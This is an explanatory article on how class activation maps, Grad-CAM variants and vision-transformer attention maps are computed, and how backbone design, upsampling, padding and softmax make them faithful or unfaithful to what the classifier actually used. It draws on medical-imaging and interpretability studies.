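# Attention maps and class activation maps as explanations: how the choice of backbone shapes what they show

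## What are these heat maps supposed to show?

A heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, scores each region of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Software overlays the scores on the image as colors, usually red for high and blue for low. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in image classifiers. Medical researchers have proposed them as a safeguard, because a doctor who can see which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis might notice when it was the wrong part. That use assumes the map shows what the network used. Yet two networks that classify equally well can give quite different maps of the same image. Some of that difference may come from what they used, but the rest comes from how the networks are built and how software computes the map.

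### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "fox" or "pneumonia". A last step usually converts the scores to probabilities. Most of the network is its backbone, which turns the image into features, numbers that describe what is in it. A small final part, the head, turns the features into class scores. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on a large, general collection of images and train it further on their own, so "backbone" covers both the architecture and this pretraining.

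Many backbones are convolutional networks. A convolution moves a small grid of learned weights across the image, multiplies the pixel values under it by those weights at every position, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern fits the weights, for instance at a vertical edge. These sums form a feature map, a grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each place. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier layers, so the features become more complex while the grids generally become coarser. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network of this type, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last block produces 1,024 feature maps of only 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The head averages each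 feature map and uses the 1,024 averages to compute a score for each of 14 medical findings.

The same study trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same X-rays. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer. Here the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so there are 400 of them. The network adds one more token, called CLS (short for "class"), which belongs to no patch, and the head computes the 14 scores from this token alone. In every layer, each token, including CLS, takes in information from all the tokens through attention, in proportions that the network computes for each image. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner within a single layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbours.

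### Class activation maps and attention maps

A class activation map (CAM) is the sum of a late layer's feature maps, each weighted by its importance for one class. A feature map that responds to pointed ears would have a large weight for "fox" and little or no weight for "bus". Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, takes its weights from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the feature map changed slightly. The CAM is a coarse grid that software enlarges to the size of the picture, so it typically looks like one or a few soft blobs of colour.

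An attention map is made from a transformer's attention weights. The simplest kind shows how much weight the CLS token gives each patch in one layer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to track how information from the patches mixes between the first layer and the last. The resulting map is a grid of small squares, in which bright squares often cluster over the main object and sometimes appear alone elsewhere. A class activation map is computed for a chosen class, so "fox" and "dog" can have different maps in the same photograph, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class.

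Researchers also use class activation maps for a purpose that has little to do with explanation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can serve as a rough outline from which a second system learns to trace objects precisely, which saves people from drawing outlines by hand. A good map for this purpose covers the whole object, regardless of which parts the classifier used. In medicine, the purpose is normally explanation, and Grad-CAM is the most common method. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found it in 20 of the 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations.

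### Faithfulness and plausibility

A model's decision evidence for an image consists of the parts of the image that, if changed, would change the model's output. A heat map is faithful to the extent that it matches this evidence, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see, such as the outline of the animal named in the label. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier, for which a plausible map highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would look for signs of the disease.

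The image region that a classifier relies on can be entirely separate from the object it names. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise foxes from photographs that all carry the printed caption "fox". Covering the caption lowers the probability of "fox" from 0.95 to 0.10, while covering the animal lowers it only to 0.93, so the caption is the decision evidence. A heat map that highlights the animal is then plausible but unfaithful, and most viewers would find it reassuring. A map that highlights the caption would be faithful, but a viewer might think the mapping method had malfunctioned.

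Common ways of scoring heat maps favour maps that look reassuring. Many evaluations compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, this comparison penalises a map that correctly marks the road. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same point about a cat recognised by the grass around it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, went further. They argued that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but that human judgement should have no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to images.

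*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) offers some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness do not reliably rise together in practice. It compared training methods that steer a classifier's explanations, in a setting with a planted shortcut. Two of the methods improved faithfulness less consistently than plausibility. Another made the classifier more robust to the shortcut, but could leave its explanations less faithful.

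Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any map reduces a complicated computation to one number per region, so it always loses some information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will find a counterexample to every method. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method that does well on one backbone may therefore need to be tested again on another.

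### Three reasons why two maps differ

When two models' maps of the same image differ, the models may be using different evidence. For example, a second fox classifier, trained on photographs without captions, could learn to recognise the animal itself. Both classifiers would then label captioned pictures "fox", but faithful maps of the two should differ.

The disagreement can also come from the read-out, the procedure that turns a network's inner numbers into a map. A procedure with the same name may differ between two architectures. Chapagai and colleagues computed Grad-CAM for their convolutional network from the last grid of features, just before the averaging. Their transformer doesn't average, so they used the patch tokens entering the attention layer of the last block. The two models were about equally good at ranking X-rays with a finding above those without it (0.847 and 0.837 on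 a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On X-rays that radiologists had marked, the highest point of the map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer.

This result does not establish that the transformer made less use of the diseased areas. The study also applied LIME and SHAP, which assign importance directly to parts of the input image, without choosing an inner layer. For the transformer, these two methods agreed fairly well on how far the importance was concentrated on the chest (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed with neither (0.08 to 0.22). This suggests that the read-out is at least part of the cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because for the convolutional network Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed with each other and LIME differed.

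Finally, the architecture may produce patterns in the map that are unrelated to the decision. A grid of 10 by 10 cells yields broad blobs even if the model based its decision on a hairline fracture. Some vision transformers develop high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with far larger values than the rest, and these can draw strong attention to a patch of empty background. Such a map looks strikingly different from a convolutional network's, but the difference may have nothing to do with which parts of the image would change either model's answer.

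All three causes can affect the same pair of maps, and each calls for a different response. If the models use different evidence, that is a finding about the models. If the maps were read out in different ways, that is a reason to apply a comparable method to both models. A pattern produced by the architecture is something to remove or discount.

Some published tests of explanations exclude the first possibility. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption but do not defend it. Under it, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption can fail on a limited set of test images. The two fox classifiers can make identical predictions for different reasons as long as every picture has a caption, and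 only a picture with the caption covered will separate them. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models reason alike, because they can reach the same score with errors on different images.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Covering the caption is an experiment on the model, and Petsiuk and colleagues turned experiments of this kind into two scores that need no human annotation. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of their importance in the heat map, starting with the most important, and records how the class probability changes. If the map is faithful, the first removals take away the evidence for the decision and the probability drops quickly. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a map with a low score counts as faithful.

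Take a model whose probability for "fox" is 0.9 on the intact picture and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the removal of 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. With straight lines between these points, the area over each quarter is the average of its two end values times 0.25:

| Pixels removed | Probability at start and end | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.1625 |
| 25 to 50% | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.0750 |
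| 50 to 75% | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.0375 |
| 75 to 100% | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0250 |
| Whole curve | | 0.3000 |

The deletion score is 0.30. Another map of the same picture might rank the animal highest and the caption near the bottom, even though the model uses the caption. The probabilities might then run 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area would be 0.625, which is a worse score even though this map looks better to a person.

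To compute the insertion score, the program instead starts from a picture without detail and restores the pixels in order of importance. A faithful map raises the probability early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

Both scores depend on what "removing" a pixel means. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set removed regions to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may label an oval piece of the picture on a blank canvas as a balloon. The altered images may also be unlike any the model was trained on.

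### How people read the maps

Viewers may be unable to tell when a plausible heat map is unfaithful. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions printed on them. Four networks were trained on sets in which the captions matched the pictures to differing degrees. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it had relied on the picture. Fifty people looked at heat maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. Their answers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, the networks had relied mainly on the picture, but viewers either rated the caption as more important or saw no difference. Viewers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The test used two kinds of gradient-based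 heat map, neither of them a class activation map, so the exact figure may not apply to class activation maps.

The wider evidence is mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without the maps. Benefits appeared in 26 of the 47, no effect in 33 and harm in 14. These counts overlap because one study can find different outcomes under different conditions, and they don't measure the size of the effects. Maps helped most consistently when the task was to find out whether a model relied on something it should not, and they rarely helped people classify images themselves. Several studies found that maps made people more willing to agree with the model, even when it was wrong. Deliberately poor maps did surprisingly little damage to performance, while well-placed ones could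 lead people to accept predictions whether or not they were correct.

An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, although the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

A heat map that exposes a model's fault does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from X-rays and case descriptions. Their accuracy was about 73% at first. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to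 predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not restore the lost accuracy, even though they visibly highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density.

Ud Din and colleagues found a similar split across the clinical literature. Explanations of all kinds increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, both with designs made for that purpose, and two found that they made matters worse. Most of the 51 studies were small and at high risk of bias, so these counts are rough. Some medical developers now word their claims accordingly. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that experts' trust rose in 86.7% of evaluations after they saw Grad-CAM maps, and describes the maps as an indicator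 of plausibility that cannot establish how the network reached its prediction.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct answer. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest separated correct alarms from false ones about as well as guessing (0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance). The models' confidence separated them better (0.646 and 0.660). In the Vietnamese data, the convolutional network's maps were better than chance, at 0.618, but its confidence was better still, at 0.685.

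## How can a class activation map highlight pixels the network did not use?

In some convolutional networks, a class activation map shows exactly how much each region added to the class score. In others, a map made with a very similar formula can highlight a region that added nothing. The difference depends on the few layers between the last feature maps and the class scores. Even an exact map is exact only for the cells of a coarse grid, and stretching that grid over the image introduces more errors.

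### Networks in which the map adds up to the score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the original class activation map for networks with a simple ending. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Let Aₖ(i) be the activation of feature map k at place i, Z the number of places in the grid, wₖ the class's weight for feature map k, and b the bias. The class score, before its conversion to a probability, is

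s = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

The order of the additions makes no difference, so the same score is also

s = b + (1/Z) Σᵢ M(i), where M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)

M is the class activation map. The class score is the sum of the map's values divided by the constant Z, plus the bias. In a grid of 49 cells, Z is 49, so a value of 9.8 raises the score by 0.2, a value of 0 contributes nothing, and a negative value lowers the score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy.

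Before displaying a raw class activation map, software usually sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the largest is 1. The displayed map therefore hides any evidence against the class, and a weakly supported prediction can look as red as a strongly supported one.

Many backbones, including the ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families, have the pooled ending. Two older designs, AlexNet and VGG, instead pass the final grid through several fully connected layers, in which each place has its own weights. To obtain maps from these networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a pooled ending and retrained. The error rate on the ImageNet photo collection rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

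### Grad-CAM's averaged gradient

Grad-CAM makes the retraining unnecessary. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the class score over feature map k:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i)

Grad-CAM at place i = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. In a network with the pooled ending, every activation in feature map k affects the score at the same rate, wₖ/Z. The average of these rates is therefore also wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM at the last feature maps gives the same picture as the original CAM.

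The formula also works in networks where CAM does not, such as VGG and networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it by using maps from an unmodified VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects. The localization error rate was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM on a retrained VGG-16, and the unmodified network kept its full classification accuracy. Vision transformers that read the class from the CLS token also lack the final average pooling that CAM requires.

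Without that ending, the gradient can vary from place to place, and the average hides the variation. For example, suppose a single feature map has two places, with activations of 4 and 1, and the class score is 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 2. The gradients are 0 and 2, so their average is 1.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 2 |
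| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM highlights the first location four times as strongly as the second. But setting the first activation to zero would leave the score at 2, while setting the second to zero would reduce the score to 0.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault. Under Grad-CAM, a feature map can enter the sum only as a whole, either with its own pattern or with every sign reversed. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation at each place before adding up the feature maps:

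HiResCAM at place i = Σₖ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the gradient at each location is the weight that the layer applies there. Each HiResCAM value is then exactly what its location contributes to the class score, and the values add up to that score minus the bias.

With two or more fully connected layers, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the head outputs the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. A small change in either doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM map is blank. Yet setting both activations to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Draelos and Carin therefore recommend HiResCAM for networks with one fully connected layer, and the original CAM for networks with the pooled ending.

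To see how far the two methods differ in practice, they removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained both on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM deviated from the exact contributions for every class in both networks. HiResCAM's deviation was zero, as the proof guarantees.

Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet. For 18 of the 20 classes, they more often judged that the Grad-CAM map focused on the named object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines (31.8% against 29.1%). Grad-CAM's averaging tends to produce larger and rounder blobs, which cover more of the object whether or not the network used all of it. In this comparison, Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible even though they were less faithful. Draelos and Carin also show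 chest CT scans on which Grad-CAM marks the heart or the body wall for a lung finding, while HiResCAM marks the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

### A network that is blind to part of the image

Normally nobody knows in advance which regions a network ignores. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau reported on networks they had built to ignore a known region.

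Their theorem concerns a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so that half cannot affect the score. All other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If the number of feature maps V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any place, including the lower half, is at least

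((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the vector of pixel values in the corresponding image patch. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not all black. Grad-CAM therefore tends to highlight any part of the image that activates the filters, even if the network has no connection from that part to the score.

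This happens because Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map from the whole grid and then applies it everywhere, including places with no connection to the output. However, the theorem is fairly weak for an untrained network. The random weights make the sum at each place as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected value is above zero only because Grad-CAM discards the negative results. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network behaves the same way.

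For that experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16, whose last feature maps have 14 rows, by permanently setting the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, cannot influence the output. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with an accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

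They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture had one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind part. According to the full version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), they made the first set by joining the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another.

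The score is the Euclidean length of the vector of map values in the blind region, as a percentage of the length for the whole map, so it differs from the region's share of area or total brightness. A uniformly grey map would score 49, and a map with only zeros in the blind region would score 0.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
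| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, scaled by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average gradient with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to keep the masked image's score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
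| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern common to the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each place | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they fail about as badly as Grad-CAM. So the cause must be the single weight per feature map, which every method in the table except HiResCAM uses. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines several class activation maps made this way, but that cannot be expected to remove an error they share. Eigen-CAM does worst, which makes sense because it does not use the class score.

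A complete barrier is an extreme case. In an ordinary VGG network the weights only differ from place to place, and the experiment does not measure how large the error is there. A network with the pooled ending cannot have such a barrier between its last feature maps and the score, because each feature map has the same weight everywhere. This affects comparisons between backbones, since a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet shows what each cell added to the score, while one from a VGG network only approximates it.

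### Why softmax leaves the map undetermined

The pooled ending removes the averaging error, but another ambiguity remains. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

Adding the same number to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. Now add a number uₖ to every class's weight for feature map k. All class scores change by the same amount, and the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The map of every class, however, becomes

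M′(i) = M(i) + Σₖ uₖ Aₖ(i)

Suppose one feature map responds to an animal at the first of two locations, with activations (2, 0), and another responds to a printed caption at the second, with activations (0, 2). Each map averages 1. The class "fox" has a weight of 2 for the animal and 0 for the caption, and "dog" has a weight of 0 for both. The scores are 2 for "fox" and 0 for "dog", the probability of "fox" is 0.88, and the class activation map for "fox" is (4, 0), entirely on the animal. Adding 3 to both classes' caption weights changes the scores to 5 and 3. The probability of "fox" is still 0.88, but its class activation map is now (4, 6), brightest on the caption. Removing the caption would not change the probability in either version.

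These two versions give the same probabilities for every image, unlike the earlier pair of fox classifiers, which agreed only on captioned pictures. The evidence for their decisions is therefore the same, but their maps differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports checking the underlying symmetry numerically with 10 classes and 1,000 random feature vectors. After 100 random changes to the weights, each including a shift of this kind, no probability had moved by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

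Gradient-based attribution has this problem too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every class score can give the gradients of a single score almost any pattern without changing the probabilities. It doesn't change the gradients of the training loss, which depends on the probabilities.

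The change also leaves the differences between classes the same. In the example, the map for "fox" minus the map for "dog" is (4, 0) both before and after the change. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, which explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. This kind of comparison cancels the common shift.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not push a classifier to link the common shift to anything in the image. But training does not make the shift large either. When the loss pushes some classes' weights up, it pushes others down by the same total, so plain gradient descent leaves the average weight vector at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then shrinks this average.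 The arbitrary part of an ordinary network's map may therefore be small, even though the probabilities do not limit it.

As a remedy, *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) proposes adding a second head to a trained network while leaving the backbone and the original head unchanged. The new head uses the sigmoid function to give each class a separate yes-or-no probability. This probability depends only on that class's score, so adding the same amount to every class's score would change it. The original head still determines the class, and the new head supplies the weights for the map, with negative weights set to zero.

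They tested the maps on pictures of 200 bird species and 196 car models by multiplying each picture by its map and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, they counted how often the network classified the image correctly and a box drawn from the map also matched the object. The table gives percentages before and after the change. A smaller drop in confidence and a higher rate of correct boxes are better.

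| Backbone and map | Average drop, birds | Average drop, cars | Correct class and box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.36 → 37.20 | 31.45 → 43.58 | 43.13 → 43.14 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 → 35.66 | 56.10 → 9.96 | 37.04 → 44.68 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 → 13.86 | 48.86 → 3.77 | 47.69 → 49.44 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 → 19.07 | 29.53 → 3.66 | 41.14 → 40.34 |

Most of the drops shrink, some sharply, while the boxes improve much less consistently. The average drop favours broad maps, since a map that was bright everywhere would leave the picture intact and score a perfect 0. But broader maps cannot explain all of the improvement. With CAM on ResNet-50, the share of car pictures for which the map raised the network's confidence went from 4.32% to 40.62%, and a uniformly bright map would not raise it at all.

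The gains also may not come from avoiding softmax. When Oh and Noh kept the negative weights, the new head's CAM maps did worse than the original ones on ImageNet, with 39.82% correct against 47.69% for ResNet-50. The benefit for these maps therefore depended on discarding negative weights, and the ablation does not include the original head with its negative weights discarded. A more basic objection is that the new map describes the second head, which did not make the decision and could weight the shared features differently.

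### From grid cells to pixels

Even if the values on the grid are exactly right, the displayed map can mislead because the grid is so coarse. Many backbones halve the grid's width and height five times, which leaves a stride, or step between cells, of 32 pixels. The usual ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels then becomes 7 by 7 cells, so software has to colour 50,176 pixels from 49 numbers. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The soft edges of the blobs come from this interpolation and contain no information about the network.

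A finer grid appears to help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. Classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but localization error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%. They attribute the better localization to the higher resolution, although they also added a layer and trained the network further.

An earlier layer gives a map with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much less well there. *FeatUp* (2024) uses a trained component to enlarge the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before the map is computed. According to the paper, this gives more precise maps, whereas ordinary ones cannot resolve small objects.

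Viewers can see that a map has low resolution, but they may not realize that each cell's value depends on far more of the image than the patch under it. The area that can influence a cell is its receptive field, which grows with every convolution and pooling step. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each cell sits over 16 by 16 pixels but has a receptive field of 196 by 196. A bright cell over a fox's ear could be caused by a caption 90 pixels away.

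In the network with the blind region, the lowest grid row that the network uses sits over pixel rows 65 to 80, but that row's receptive field reaches down to pixel row 170. HiResCAM correctly gives zero to all the grid rows below. After enlargement, Taimeskhanov and colleagues report, the map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% has no influence on the output. HiResCAM therefore scores perfectly in the blind region but also leaves blank the 82 pixel rows just above it, which can change the output.

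A pixel's influence on a cell usually falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of the cell's receptive field to its edge. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) uses this curve instead of bilinear interpolation to spread each cell's value over the image. The result more closely matches the area that typically influences a cell, but a fixed curve cannot show which pixels mattered in a particular picture.

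Receptive fields can also have unusual shapes, which then appear in the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of DeepLab, a network whose convolutions skip pixels at regular intervals. Its class activation maps have a checkerboard pattern even when the image contains a single object. The pattern comes from the spacing of the convolutions, but someone comparing the map with the smooth blob from a ResNet might conclude that DeepLab had used scattered fragments of the object.

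### Padding at the borders

At the edge of an image, a convolution needs neighbouring values that do not exist. Most networks use zeros instead, a method called zero padding. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an all-zero image to a network that detects traffic lights, so any structure in the feature maps had to come from the network. The first layer's feature maps were uniform. From the second layer on, the border differed from the interior, and in later layers the difference grew into lines that spread inwards.

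These lines affected what the network could detect. In one road scene, a clearly visible traffic light scored only 7% because it lay in an affected band. Shifting the picture up or down allowed the network to find the light. Retraining the network with mirrored values instead of zeros at the border raised the detector's average precision from 49.58% to 57% at the usual standard for a correct box.

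Whether padding affects all sides equally depends on the backbone and the size of the image. ResNet and MobileNet pad the grid each time they halve it. With an input of 224 pixels, the filters cover the zeros at the top and left but not those at the bottom and right, which makes some of the learned filters lopsided. An input of 225 pixels avoids this, and retraining at that size made the filters more symmetrical and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG halves its grid without padding, so its filters stay largely symmetrical at either size. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes individual units that respond to padding and concludes that most models trained with fixed padding probably contain them.

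Alsallakh and colleagues examined feature maps and a detector, not class activation maps. But a class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so a border pattern in a heavily weighted feature map will carry over. In a network with the pooled ending, the resulting bright strip would correctly mark cells whose activations raised the score, though it would be a mistake to credit the pixels underneath them.

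Padding may not be the only source of patterns that have little to do with the image. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps of two convolutional networks stayed in nearly the same quadrant whatever defect a wafer had.

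## Does an attention map show what decided the output?

An attention map shows where a transformer's tokens took information from, but not how that information affected the class score, so the brightest patch on the map can contribute nothing to the score. Several newer methods combine attention with the class score and come closer to showing what decided the output, though all rely on approximations.

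### How attention mixes tokens

In each attention layer, the network multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another's key determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. If the CLS token has the query q, and token i has the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ, then

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

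o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the query, aᵢ is the attention weight that CLS gives to token i, and o is what CLS receives. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Every other token does the same with its own query, so the weights form a square matrix A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) with one row for each receiving token, and the output is AV.

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each in a head with its own matrices. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every image. Each layer merges its heads' outputs and adds the result to the token's previous vector, a step called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and a second residual connection adds the network's output to the token's vector.

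To make a CLS attention map, software usually takes the CLS row of the last layer's attention matrix, averages it over the heads, drops the weight that CLS gives to itself, and arranges the remaining weights in a grid.

### What the map leaves out

Suppose the CLS token gives one patch a weight of 0.6, another patch 0.2, and itself the remaining 0.2. The first patch's value adds 0 to the class score per unit of weight, and the second's adds 5. The first patch therefore contributes 0.6 × 0 = 0, and the second contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. The attention map shows the first patch three times as bright as the second, although only the second of these patches affects the score.

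A value vector can add nothing because it is very short or because it points in a direction that the head ignores for this class. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) includes a variant that multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector. That would correct the map for a short vector but not for one that points in an irrelevant direction.

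A patch that contributes nothing can still affect the output, because the weights must add up to 1. If the network could not attend to the first patch, the other two weights would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the second patch would add 2.5 instead of 1. Attention to the first patch therefore lowered the score, but the map shows only a bright square there.

By the last layer, the patch tokens have exchanged information many times, so a token that started as a patch of sky may carry information about the fox below it. The CLS token has also collected information in earlier layers, and the residual connection carries it to the head regardless of what the last layer attends to. The map also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or suppress the information that attention delivered.

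An attention map may not depend on the class the network predicts. In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) froze a backbone that had learned from unlabeled images and trained only a linear head on top. Training the head therefore left the attention maps unchanged. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a transformer to separate benign from malignant lung nodules. Its attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whichever answer the network gave. Such a map confirms that the network found the nodule, but it doesn't show what made the nodule look malignant, which a doctor would want to know.

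### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace attention back through all the layers. They first average the heads of layer l into one matrix Wₗ. Because of the residual connection, a layer turns the tokens V into V + WₗV, or (I + Wₗ)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row add up to 1 again:

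Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives the rollout:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The map is the CLS row of R. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from a patch to CLS, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a two-layer network processes an image with two patches. In the first layer, CLS attends only to itself and both patches attend only to the second patch. In the second layer, CLS attends only to the first patch. A last-layer map puts all the weight on the first patch. Rollout gives 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to CLS, because half of the first patch's token comes from the second patch after the first layer.

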